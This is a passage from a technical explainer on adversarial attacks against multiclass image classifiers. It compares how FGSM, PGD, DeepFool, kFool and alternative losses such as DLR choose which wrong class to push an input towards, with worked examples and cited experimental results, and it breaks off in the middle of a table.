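The weights do change, because A's lead over B grows from 0.1 to 1, which raises A's share from 52% to 73%. The weighted average is now proportional to (2.1, −1.1, 1), so FGSM steps along (+, −, +) and reaches A at ε = 0.125. This direction is now optimal, even though the classifier's decisions have not changed. A factor of 2.9 would have been enough to flip the second sign.

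As the factor grows, the weight concentrates on the runner-up, while shrinking the factor towards zero gives every wrong class nearly equal weight, regardless of its probability. A larger scale helps FGSM only if the runner-up is also the nearest class. If u_A were half as long, A's boundary would be at 0.25 and B's still at 0.1375. With large logits, FGSM would then move towards A, the runner-up, and need almost twice the budget needed to reach B.

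The scale has no effect on DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.). For each class, DeepFool divides the logit gap by the dual norm of the gradient difference, then steps towards the class with the smallest ratio. The factor of 10 cancels in this ratio, which is also the step size, so the ℓ∞ version takes a step of 0.125 towards A at either scale.

Two networks with identical decision boundaries can have different FGSM success rates at the same ε because one has larger logits, so success rates can be a misleading measure of robustness.

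### Can FGSM fail at every budget?

In a linear model with no limits on pixel values, FGSM always succeeds at some ε if the loss gradient is not zero. Let s be the vector of signs of ∇J. Then ∇J·s is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is positive. It also equals

Σ p_k (u_k·s)

Every p_k is positive, so u_k·s must be positive for at least one wrong class. The gap to that class falls by ε(u_k·s) and reaches zero at a finite ε. The label changes just beyond that point, unless another wrong class already scores higher than the correct one.

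The condition on the gradient is necessary because the contributions of competing classes can cancel completely. Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel x as input and gives the correct class a logit of 0, class A a logit of x − 1 and class B a logit of −x − 1. At x = 0 there is a decision boundary at distance 1 on each side, but the loss gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM could not fool real networks on every image in some datasets, even with a very large ε. For their comparisons, they used the smallest ε that caused errors on 90% of the images.

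Two assumptions of the proof can fail here. The first is that pixel values have no limits. If an attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, every pixel that FGSM moves has reached black or white by ε = 1, and increasing ε further has no effect.

The second is linearity. FGSM chooses its direction at the original image, and the gap may stop falling further along. Suppose a two-class network has the gap

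f = 1 − x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 0.5)

and the input starts at (0, 0). FGSM raises both pixels equally, so the gap falls to 0.2 at ε = 0.5 and then rises again. It never reaches zero, although the gap at (0.5, 1) is −0.1. The attack fails at every ε even though there are only two classes and the initial direction is the best first-order choice.

Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also allowed FGSM any ε, but used its targeted version. With a randomly chosen target class, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and only 2% of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The proof does not extend to targeted attacks, because a third class can still score higher than the target, even in a linear model. When they counted only the easiest target for each image, the success rates were 99% to 100%. That test gives the attacker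 a separate direction for each target, whereas ordinary FGSM has only one.

### Attacking one competitor at a time

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that FGSM "does not have a clean interpretation in the multiclass setting". They write its direction as the sign of a weighted sum of all the logit gradients, where the correct class has weight p_y − 1 and each other class k has weight p_k. Rearranging that sum into gradient differences gives an interpretation, but it also supports their criticism. The sum combines the differences for all the wrong classes, even though only one of them has to overtake the correct class to change the label.

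Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' locally linear attack treats the problem as K−1 two-class problems. For each wrong class k, it computes the perturbation ε sign(u_k). It then applies the perturbation that leaves a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one or, if none gets ahead, closest to it. In a linear model without pixel limits, this succeeds whenever any ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can, because a successful perturbation must close the gap between the correct class and some wrong class k, and ε sign(u_k) reduces that gap as much as possible. The attack needs a gradient for every class, while FGSM needs only one. In a neural network, the gradient differences change as the input changes, and they do not claim that the attack is optimal there.

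The paper's two-class tests used MNIST's 3s and 7s. At ε = 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of a linear SVM from 98.64% to 0.25%. The paper also attacks a small neural network with ten hidden units, which classified 99.33% of unperturbed images correctly. FGSM and the locally linear attack are identical for this network, so the paper plots them as a single curve.

The experiment on all ten digits used a four-layer convolutional network and ε = 0.2. It tested the network with and without a defence that keeps only the largest 3.5% of an image's wavelet coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of localised patterns.

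| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.97% |
| FGSM | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear attack | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Iterative FGSM | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| Iterative locally linear attack | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The two single-step attacks have the same budget and differ only in direction. On the undefended network, the locally linear attack lowers accuracy by 13.6 percentage points more than FGSM does. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tried three ways of computing gradients through the defence, and the locally linear attack was stronger than FGSM with all three, by 2 to 8 points.

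These results are good evidence that aiming at one competing class can beat the weighted average, though they come from one small network and an easy dataset. They are much weaker evidence about how the number of classes affects FGSM. The gap between 0.25% and 42.01% has several possible causes, because the two-class SVM is linear, the ten-class network is not, and the perturbation budgets also differ.

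### What repeated small steps change

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones of size α:

x_{i+1} = clip(x_i + α sign(∇J(x_i, y)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the ε budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as the most popular white-box attack at the time.

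FGSM, BIM and PGD all lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class by maximising cross-entropy, as *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) notes. But BIM and PGD recompute the gradient after every step, which updates the gradient differences and their weights. If a step raises the leading competitor's logit more than the others, that competitor has more weight in the next step. Its weight can grow quickly because the weights depend exponentially on the logits.

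This happens in the three-class example if we change one number, making u_A (4, −3, 2), and keep the original logits. FGSM still steps along (+, +, +) and now needs ε = 0.33, while a step aimed at A needs 0.11. BIM also starts along (+, +, +), but A now gains on B with every step. After all three pixels have moved by 0.19, A's lead is large enough to flip the second sign, and BIM steps toward A from then on. With small enough steps, it succeeds at any budget above 0.19.

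Recomputing the weights is not always enough. In the original example, a step along (+, +, +) raises A and B equally, so their relative weights never change and BIM keeps stepping in the same direction. It needs ε = 0.5, as FGSM does.

PGD's random start can break this tie. At ε = 0.15, about three-quarters of random starting points give A or B enough of a lead for the attack to succeed. The rest end up with all three pixels at their upper limit, where the attack stalls. Several restarts make failure unlikely, and targeting each wrong class in turn works without depending on the random start.

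*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) makes the same argument with a linear three-class classifier that has a single input variable. Only one wrong class is within reach, and an attack that targets the larger of the two wrong logits moves towards that class from half of the starting points. Two random restarts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while two runs that each target a different wrong class always succeed.

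Small steps also help when the network is nonlinear. In the two-pixel example where FGSM fails at every ε, BIM with steps of 0.1 and a budget of at least 0.9 reaches the kink at x₁ = 0.5. It then moves x₁ back and forth around the kink while x₂ keeps rising, and crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0.9) after nine steps. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with random target classes, iterating raised the success rate to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet.

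The results of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues fit this account. The locally linear attack's 13.6-point advantage over FGSM disappears when both attacks iterate, and iterative FGSM finishes one point ahead. The comparison is not exact, because iterative FGSM took 1,000 steps of 0.01 and the iterative locally linear attack took 100 steps of 0.05. It also does not separate the effect of updating the class weights from the effect of following a curved boundary.

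Adding more steps eventually stops helping the attacker. On the defended network, iterative FGSM with steps of 0.05 reduced accuracy to 75.52% after 20 steps and 75.10% after 1,000. PGD with 100 random restarts, using the same approximation for the defence's gradient, reduced it to 64.62%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an attacker may sometimes do better by making a large change at once, as a random start does, because this switches more ReLU units and exploits the network's nonlinearity.

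### Rounding errors in confident networks

When a classifier is very confident, rounding errors can give FGSM the wrong signs. Computers usually store probabilities and gradients in 32-bit format, which is precise to about seven significant digits. When the correct class's logit is more than about 17 above the next highest, its probability p_y usually rounds to exactly 1. The correct class's coefficient in the gradient, p_y − 1, then becomes zero.

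The wrong classes' probabilities are tiny at this point but don't round to zero, so the computed gradient raises the wrong logits without lowering the correct one. This can give a useless direction. Suppose the logits in the original three-class example are 20 times larger, and the correct logit's own gradient was (−5, 0, 0) before scaling. The exact gradient has the optimal signs (+, −, +). The rounded gradient has signs (−, −, +), and a step in that direction changes neither gap, so FGSM fails at every ε. If the correct logit leads by more than about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero and the computed gradient vanishes.

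Carlini and Wagner found vanishing gradients in networks trained with defensive distillation. This defence divides the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards, so the network learns to produce much larger logits. With T = 100, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and the gradient was almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax fixed the L-BFGS attack but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. Their own attacks, which work with the logits directly, still succeeded on every image.

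Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale by running 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective, but dividing the logits made it much stronger. On the full test set, the network's accuracy was 81.30% without an attack and 79.67% under an improved version of PGD with cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, reduced it to 40.22%.

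Yu and colleagues correct the scale automatically. Before each step, they divide the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiply the result by a factor that minimises a bound on the relative rounding error. On the same network, this lowered the accuracy after 100 steps from 79.12% to 40.12%. On the other CIFAR-10 networks they tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points.

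They attribute the improvements to smaller rounding errors. For the network by Atzmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein's count of zero entries supports this. For the others, the improvements could also have a second cause, because rescaling changes the class weights. In the ten-logit illustration by Yu and colleagues, the two largest logits differ by only 0.2. An earlier version of their method, which scales this gap to exactly 1, would multiply all the logits by 5 and raise the runner-up's share of the weight from 62% to 99.6%. This would change the direction of the attack even in exact arithmetic. Repeating the unscaled attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two causes, since it reduces rounding errors without changing the weights.

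## How does DeepFool choose which class to move towards?

DeepFool moves towards the class whose boundary it can reach with the smallest step. It follows the gradient difference for that class alone, whereas FGSM follows an average of the gradient differences for all the wrong classes. DeepFool's choice gives the exact minimal perturbation for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it gives only an estimate, which DeepFool revises after every step.

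### The nearest face of a polyhedron

Let c be the class that the classifier assigns to the unperturbed input x. For each competing class k, let g_k be the logit gap and u_k the gradient difference, now taken relative to c. If the logits are linear, a perturbation r stays inside c's polyhedron as long as

u_k · r < g_k for every competitor k

Each of these conditions is a two-class problem with a flat boundary, so the distance formula for two classes applies to each one:

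d_k = g_k / ‖u_k‖₂

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute this ratio for all K−1 competitors and select the class with the smallest, which is the nearest class. The step is the perpendicular projection of x onto that class's boundary:

r = (g_k / ‖u_k‖₂²) u_k

Projecting the input onto its boundary with class k could land it where a third class outscores both c and k, because only part of a pairwise boundary separates decision regions. This can't happen when k is the nearest class. All of c's other boundaries are at least d_k away, so a step of length d_k can touch them but can't cross them. The input therefore keeps its label until the end of the step, where c and k tie. No shorter perturbation can make another class tie with c, so this one is minimal.

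The same argument shows why DeepFool doesn't need to determine which classes border the current region. In the earlier example with classes A, B, C and D, the point (0, 0) lies in A's region, which shares no border with D's. The distances from the point to A's pairwise boundaries are 1 for C, 2 for B and 4 for D, so DeepFool moves towards C. A step to D's boundary would pass through B's region first. In general, a boundary that can only be reached by crossing another can't be the closest.

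### Why the logit gap alone is not enough

Suppose the runner-up class has a logit gap of 1 and a gradient difference of norm 2, while a third class has a gap of 1.5 and a norm of 6. The runner-up's boundary is at a distance of 1/2 = 0.5 and the third class's is at 1.5/6 = 0.25, so DeepFool moves towards the third class. The third class has a larger gap, but that gap closes three times as fast per unit of distance. The runner-up would be nearest only if the third class's norm were below 3.

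The choice also depends on how the attacker measures size. For a general ℓp norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the ℓ2 norm of the gradient difference by its dual norm, with q = p/(p−1). DeepFool then selects the class with the smallest g_k/‖u_k‖_q and changes pixel j by

r_j = g_k |u_kj|^(q−1) sign(u_kj) / ‖u_k‖_q^q

With p = 2, the formula gives the projection above, and with p = ∞ it gives the sign step from the two-class case. With p = 1, q is infinite and the formula doesn't apply, but the attack can still work by changing only the pixel with the largest slope, as before.

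Suppose an image has four pixels and two competing classes, A and B, both with a gap of 1. The gradient difference is (3, 0, 0, 0) for A and (1, 1, 1, 1) for B.

| Norm of the perturbation | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1 | A |
| ℓ2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.5 | A |
| ℓ∞ | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 | B |

A's logit responds to only one pixel, so changing the other three doesn't help an attacker reach A. B's logit responds equally to all four, and under ℓ∞ the attacker can change all four by the same amount as one without making the perturbation larger. As p increases, DeepFool switches from A to B at about p = 4.8. Two DeepFool runs on the same image can therefore end in different classes just because they use different norms. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a Python library of attacks, accordingly lists the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions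 as separate attacks.

### The algorithm for a neural network

In a neural network, the gaps and gradient differences at x only approximate the faces, so DeepFool repeats the linear calculation, as in the two-class case. At each step, it builds a polyhedron from the boundaries linearised at the current point and moves to the nearest face.

1. Compute the logits at the current point x_i, and from them the gap between the original class c and each competitor.
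2. Compute the gradient of each logit at x_i and subtract c's gradient from the others.
3. Divide each gap by the norm of its gradient difference and select the class with the smallest ratio.
4. Step to that class's linearised boundary.
5. If the label is still c, return to step 1 at the new point. Otherwise stop, add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, as in the two-class version.

Class c remains the reference throughout, but the target may change because DeepFool repeats step 3 from scratch each time. The attack stops as soon as any class other than c has the highest logit, even if DeepFool was moving towards a different one.

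DeepFool can change its target class between steps, which can make the final perturbation larger than necessary. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the current class has a logit of 0 everywhere, class A has the logit −2 + 2x₁ − 0.75x₁², and class B has the logit x₂ − 1.2. At (0, 0), A's logit is 2 below the current class's and has a slope of 2, so A's linearised boundary is at a distance of 1. B's boundary is at a distance of 1.2, so DeepFool moves towards A, to (1, 0). There, A's logit is still 0.75 below the current class's and its slope has fallen to 0.5, so its new linearised boundary is another 1.5 away. B's boundary is still 1.2 away, so DeepFool switches to B and reaches its boundary at (1, 1.2). The total perturbation has a length of about 1.56, compared with 1.2 for moving straight to B.

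The total perturbation has length 1.56 before DeepFool adds the final 2%. Going straight to B would have taken 1.2, and nothing shorter works, because A's logit never rises above −0.67. DeepFool's first step was wasted, and the algorithm could not undo it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their algorithm greedy and say that it may not converge to the minimal perturbation. DeepFool takes the best step from the current point under the current linear approximation, but the goal is to minimise the distance from the original image. A class that looks closest at the start may turn out to be unreachable, and the boundary of a class that DeepFool ignored may curve towards the input. The researchers report that the perturbations are very small in practice and believe they approximate the minimum well. Later attacks found smaller ones but needed much more computation, according to *Revisiting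 DeepFool* (2023), an earlier version of the SuperDeepFool paper.

Rauber and colleagues consider it close to impossible to find the true minimum perturbation in any practical setting. A heuristic that misses it makes a network look more robust than it is, so they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

### What the published code does differently

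Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, so FGSM needs one backward pass, for the loss, while DeepFool needs one for every logit at every step. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is 1,000 backward passes per step.

The authors' code avoids most of this computation. In the copy hosted by the GitHub account CausalLearning, the program ranks the classes by logit at the unperturbed image and by default keeps the top ten, which are the current class and nine competitors. Each step then takes ten backward passes. The program never updates the list, even if the ranking changes during the attack. The implementation in the CleverHans attack library also selects ten candidates by logit unless the user asks for more. This limit makes no difference for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, but for ImageNet it leaves out 990 of the 999 competitors.

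The list contains the classes with the smallest logit gaps, but the nearest class may have a larger gap and be left out. If the nearest of the nine competitors lies at distance d and the last of them has a gap of g, every excluded class has a gap of at least g. An excluded class can therefore be nearer only if its gradient difference has a norm above g/d. With d = 0.25 and g = 5, the norm would have to exceed 20, compared with 6 for the third class in the earlier example. The shortcut is therefore fairly safe when the logits fall off quickly after the first few classes and less safe when many classes have similar logits. The attack can still end in an excluded class by accident, because the program uses all the logits when it checks the label.

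The code also applies the overshoot earlier than the published algorithm does. The algorithm multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 after the loop ends, but in the earlier one-pixel example the loop would never end. Even with a linear classifier, the first step leads to an exact tie. The code therefore enlarges the total perturbation by 2% before each label check, which stops the one-pixel attack after a few steps. The Python version also computes the next gradients with the enlarged perturbation applied.

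DeepFool's Python code lengthens every step by 0.0001 to avoid numerical problems. Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues (2025), in *Improved DeepFool*, warn that this constant may make some steps too long, which matters most for inputs already very close to a boundary. The code also stops after 50 steps in Python or 100 in MATLAB, so it can return a perturbation that doesn't change the label. Such failures can distort average perturbation sizes if they aren't checked for first.

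Other implementations of DeepFool differ in their details, so results may vary between libraries. The Python code for DeepFool doesn't keep pixels within their valid range, while CleverHans lets the user set a minimum and a maximum. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* returns an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it, which the original algorithm does not do.

### Choosing the class in a single step

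DeepFool rarely reaches its step limit. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues ran it on two ImageNet networks with unstandardised images, it needed fewer than two steps on average, which raises the question of whether one well-chosen step would be enough.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe a DeepFool variant called YOAO that examines the gradients of all classes relative to the true class and produces its perturbation in a single iteration. They cite a 68% increase in success rate over the original DeepFool. If that is a relative increase, DeepFool must have succeeded on no more than 60% of the inputs, since YOAO can't exceed 100%. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, so the comparison presumably restricted its steps or the size of its perturbations. The figure is weak evidence of which attack finds the smaller perturbation when neither is restricted.

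Whether a single step saves computation depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, one step takes ten backward passes, while DeepFool takes up to 19 on average. With 1,000 classes, one step that examines every class takes 1,000 passes, while DeepFool with its ten candidates still takes about 19. Examining every class is worthwhile only if the nearest class is often outside the top ten.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues also tried momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one and is used to speed up the training of networks. With momentum, if DeepFool's target class changes between steps, part of the new step still points towards the old class. In their tests, momentum slightly reduced the number of steps but increased the average perturbation size on both networks and both sets of images.

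### Pushing the true class out of the first k places

DeepFool stops when another class overtakes the current one. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) point out in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* that this usually just swaps the top two classes. Search engines and image-recognition services often return several labels, so a user who sees the correct one in second place may hardly notice the attack. The paper sets a harder goal, pushing the true class out of the top k.

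To push the true class out of the top k predictions, an attacker must make at least k competitors overtake it. The attacker therefore has to choose k pairwise boundaries to cross instead of one. With 999 competitors and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five. Comparing K−1 ratios no longer solves the problem, even for a linear classifier.

kFool scales the gradient differences of k competing classes to length 1 and adds them. It moves in the direction of this sum, which reduces the total distance to the k linearised boundaries fastest. The step length is the total distance divided by the length of the sum. Like DeepFool, kFool then recomputes everything and repeats until the attack succeeds.

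The three-class example from the discussion of FGSM shows how different the two goals are. The gradient differences were u_A = (4, −3, 1) and u_B = (−3, 4, 1), with gaps of 1 and 1.1. DeepFool's ℓ2 step towards A has length 0.196 and closes the gap to A, but it widens the gap to B from 1.1 to almost 2, so the true class stays in second place. For k = 2, kFool takes the step (0.35, 0.35, 0.70), which has length 0.857. Compromising between A and B made FGSM inefficient, but the attacker needs to do so here because both classes must overtake the true class.

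This step takes A just past the true class but leaves B short by 0.05. The smallest perturbation that brings both level with the true class is (0.343, 0.357, 0.700), which is almost the same length. Repeating the kFool step with the same two classes wouldn't help in this linear example, because the excess for A and the shortfall for B cancel in the formula, so the next step has length zero. Making the first step 5% longer would help. If the two boundaries were equally far away, kFool would land exactly where they meet.

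Tursynbek and colleagues describe the classes kFool uses as the k nearest, but their pseudocode sorts the classes by logit and takes the highest. These can be different classes, as the example with distances of 0.5 and 0.25 shows. Dividing each logit gap by the norm of its gradient before sorting would match the description, but would require computing a gradient for every class.

Tursynbek and colleagues also use kFool to build universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool the classifier on most images. They go through a set of images and add a kFool step to the pattern for each image on which it doesn't yet fool the classifier. They shrink the pattern whenever it exceeds the size limit.

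### From an attack to a guarantee

An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a robustness certificate gives a lower bound. For linear classifiers, the ratio that DeepFool uses to choose a class gives both bounds.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove such certificates for a classifier that first reduces an image to a short list of features, each a weighted sum of pixels, and then computes linear logits from those features. The logits are still linear in the pixels, so the polyhedron picture applies. Their theorem for ℓ∞ guarantees that the label stays the same under every perturbation of size ε or less if

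g_k > ε‖u_k‖₁ for every competitor k

The ℓ2 theorem has the same form, with ‖u_k‖₂ as the norm. Both theorems follow from applying the two-class inequality to each competing class. Dividing by the norm shows that the guarantee holds for every ε below the smallest g_k/‖u_k‖, which is the distance to the nearest class.

Steunou and colleagues call the certificates exact, although they prove only that perturbations below this size are harmless. In a linear model, DeepFool's step reaches the boundary at exactly this size, so the upper and lower bounds coincide. If pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, the guarantee still holds but may be too cautious, because the attacker may not be able to take the best step.

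A certificate has to account for every other class. In the example with distances of 0.5 and 0.25, checking only the runner-up would certify the image up to 0.5, even though a perturbation just over 0.25 changes its label. The ten-class shortcut can also miss the nearest class, which would make an attack's perturbation larger than necessary but would make a certificate false. Checking all the classes takes little computation in a linear model, because the gradient differences are the same for every input. Ten classes have 45 pairs, so 45 norms are enough for a whole test set.

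Steunou and colleagues use the theorems to argue for sparse features, each of which depends on only a few pixels. Sparsity tends to lower the norms in the denominator, so they conclude that the certified sizes increase. This follows only if the logit gaps don't shrink too. They would shrink if the classifier had smaller weights throughout.

For a neural network, the ratio at a single point is not a guarantee because it can be too large, as in the two-class example where DeepFool overshot a curved boundary. A valid certificate needs a bound on the gradient differences that holds throughout the region around the input. Steunou and colleagues therefore switch to such worst-case bounds when the classifier on top of the features is nonlinear.

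The ratio still describes the linearised network, and Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study which linearised classifiers keep their nearest boundary as far as possible from a training image x. A classifier with constant logits has no boundary, which would make the problem trivial, so they require every pairwise boundary of the true class to lie within λ of the all-zero image. By the triangle inequality, no boundary can then be further from x than ‖x‖₂ + λ. They prove that the most robust classifiers are ones whose logit gradients at x are all multiples of x. The gradient differences then all lie along a single line, so the shortest attack on the linearised model only makes the image brighter or fainter.

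## Do attacks end in the runner-up class, and does the choice of target matter?

Researchers have rarely measured which class an untargeted attack ends in. The few available figures suggest that on ordinary networks the final class is usually one of the five that scored highest before the attack. DeepFool ended in the runner-up class about two-thirds of the time, and FGSM less than half the time. How often attacks end in the nearest class is still unclear, because these studies record the rank of the final class but not the distance to its boundary.

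### Where attacks end

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked three networks trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They checked how each network had ranked the final class before the attack. A class picked at random would be the runner-up 0.3% of the time.

| Attack | Network | Ended in the runner-up | Ended in third to fifth place | Ended lower |
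|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | AlexNet | 29.9% | 28.3% | 41.8% |
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 32.5% | 29.6% |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.1% | 32.8% | 26.1% |
| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.4% | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 27.6% | 5.3% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 26.3% | 7.9% |

FGSM's direction averages over 364 wrong classes, so its wider spread is to be expected. DeepFool aims at the nearest class, so its results suggest that the runner-up is the nearest class in most cases, but with many exceptions.

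The DeepFool figures need some caution. Li and colleagues used the public code, which by default considers only nine competing classes and so gives lower-ranked classes little chance of becoming the new label. The sample may also be small, because the ResNet-50 percentages are exactly what 38 images would give. DeepFool evidently left many labels unchanged. ResNet-50 was right on 54% of the images before the attack and still right on 43% afterwards. If every label had changed, it could have been right on at most about 39%, the sum of the 31% of images whose true class had ranked second to fifth and the 8% on which the attack ended in a class ranked below fifth.

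Results on ImageNet are similar, although the set-up was different. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made adversarial images on one network and checked which labels other networks gave them. They used seven networks and two attacks, PGD with a large budget of 38/255 and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Of the 289,244 images that fooled another network, 59.6% ended in the second or third class of that network's original ranking, and 71.1% in the second to fifth.

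Many of these errors are between closely related classes. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 130 are dogs and their relatives, and 84.6% of the adversarial images made from images of these classes were classified as another class in the group. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack.

Studies of ten-class classifiers report which pairs of classes are confused, not how the model originally ranked the class in which an attack ends. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found that most errors by CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks fell within a few pairs, such as cat and dog or car and truck, usually in both directions. Other pairs, such as plane and ship, share a background more than a shape. *Improving Adversarial Robustness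 with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) also reports that attacked cats tend to be classified as dogs. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that PGD errors tend to stay within the same broad category.

The final class also depends on what the attack is allowed to change. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) compared two attacks on handwritten digits and recorded the easiest target for each digit. For a 9, the easiest target was most often a 7 under the first attack (42%) and a 4 under the second (63%). The second attack seems to rely on removing ink, and no target stood out for a 1, which has little ink to remove.

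An attack that continues past the boundary can also end in another class. Li and colleagues ran FGSM on AlexNet with and without requiring the wrong class to reach a set probability, then tried to guess the original class from the final one. Five guesses included the original class 37% of the time without the requirement, but only 22% when the wrong class had to reach a probability of 0.9. They suggest that the attack can't always raise the probability of the class it usually ends in that high, and so ends in a different one.

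Tursynbek and colleagues measured how far attacks push the true class down the classifier's ranking. With an FGSM budget large enough to fool the classifier on about 90% of images, the true class dropped out of the top two on 43% of MNIST images and 79% of CIFAR-10 images, and out of the top five on 6% and 44%, respectively. DeepFool never pushed the true class below second place on MNIST.

### Lowering one probability is not the same as being overtaken

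With more than two classes, the attack that raises the loss most may not be the one that changes the label. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) illustrates this with two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255.

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the leading wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
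| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Logit of the true class | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Logit gap to the leading wrong class | 0.402 | −0.503 |

The failed attack has the higher loss, so an attack that kept the image with the highest loss would keep the wrong one. The failed attack spreads the remaining 70% of the probability over nine classes, while the successful one puts most of the remainder on a single class. The true class's logit is lower in the failed attack, so an attack that only minimised that logit would also favour the wrong image.

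A very low or very high loss does determine whether the attack succeeded. If the true class has a probability above one half, no other class can have a higher one. If its probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, at least one other class must have a higher one. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 therefore means the attack failed, and a loss above 2.30 means it succeeded. With 1,000 classes, the upper threshold rises to 6.91, so the range of losses that could mean either outcome is much wider.

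### Losses based on the leading competitor

Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem with a loss that compares the true class to its strongest competitor. They use it in a minimum-norm attack, but it also works in PGD:

L = max f_k − f_y, where k runs over the wrong classes

This quantity is minus the smallest logit gap, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is the gradient difference u_k for the leading wrong class, and the other wrong classes don't contribute to it. In the earlier three-class example, a sign step along this gradient is the best step towards class A. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales the gradient without changing its direction.

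Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could still cause numerical trouble. They propose the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides by a second difference between logits:

DLR = −(f_y − max f_k) / (f_(1) − f_(3))

Here f_(1) and f_(3) are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one.

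The denominator also changes the direction. Let a be the runner-up and b the third-ranked class. While the true class still leads, the DLR gradient is a positive multiple of

g_b u_a − g_a u_b

Cross-entropy adds the gradient differences of the two competitors, while DLR subtracts one from the other. DLR therefore raises the runner-up and holds the third class down, instead of pushing towards both. In the three-class example the result is (7.4, −7.3, 0.1), and its signs match the best step towards A. However, both gradient differences contain −∇f_y, the part that lowers the true class's logit, and this part almost cancels when the two gaps are nearly equal. This is why the third entry, where the gradient differences for A and B agree, is so small.

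The logit-gap and DLR losses both follow the runner-up, which need not be the nearest class. In the earlier ℓ2 example, the runner-up was at a distance of 0.5 and a third class at 0.25. Suppose the two gradient differences are perpendicular and the budget is 0.3. The logit-gap loss moves towards the runner-up and fails, and DLR also starts by moving away from the third class. Cross-entropy gives the third class only 38% of the weight, but that class's gradient difference is three times as long as the runner-up's, so the step points mostly towards the third class. It crosses that class's boundary at 0.285 and succeeds. Comparing only the leading classes therefore does not always give a better direction than cross-entropy's weighted average.

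### How much the loss changes the results

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They used Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit-gap loss and 48.5% with DLR. The last two averages are close, but on individual networks the logit-gap loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. For ℓ2 attacks the choice of loss made little difference.

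Schwinn and colleagues repeated the comparison on 19 CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They added their own loss, Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds random noise to the probabilities so that the attack tries more classes. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the attacks on five of the networks, which are named after the researchers who trained them.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit gap | DLR | Jitter |
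|---|---|---|---|---|
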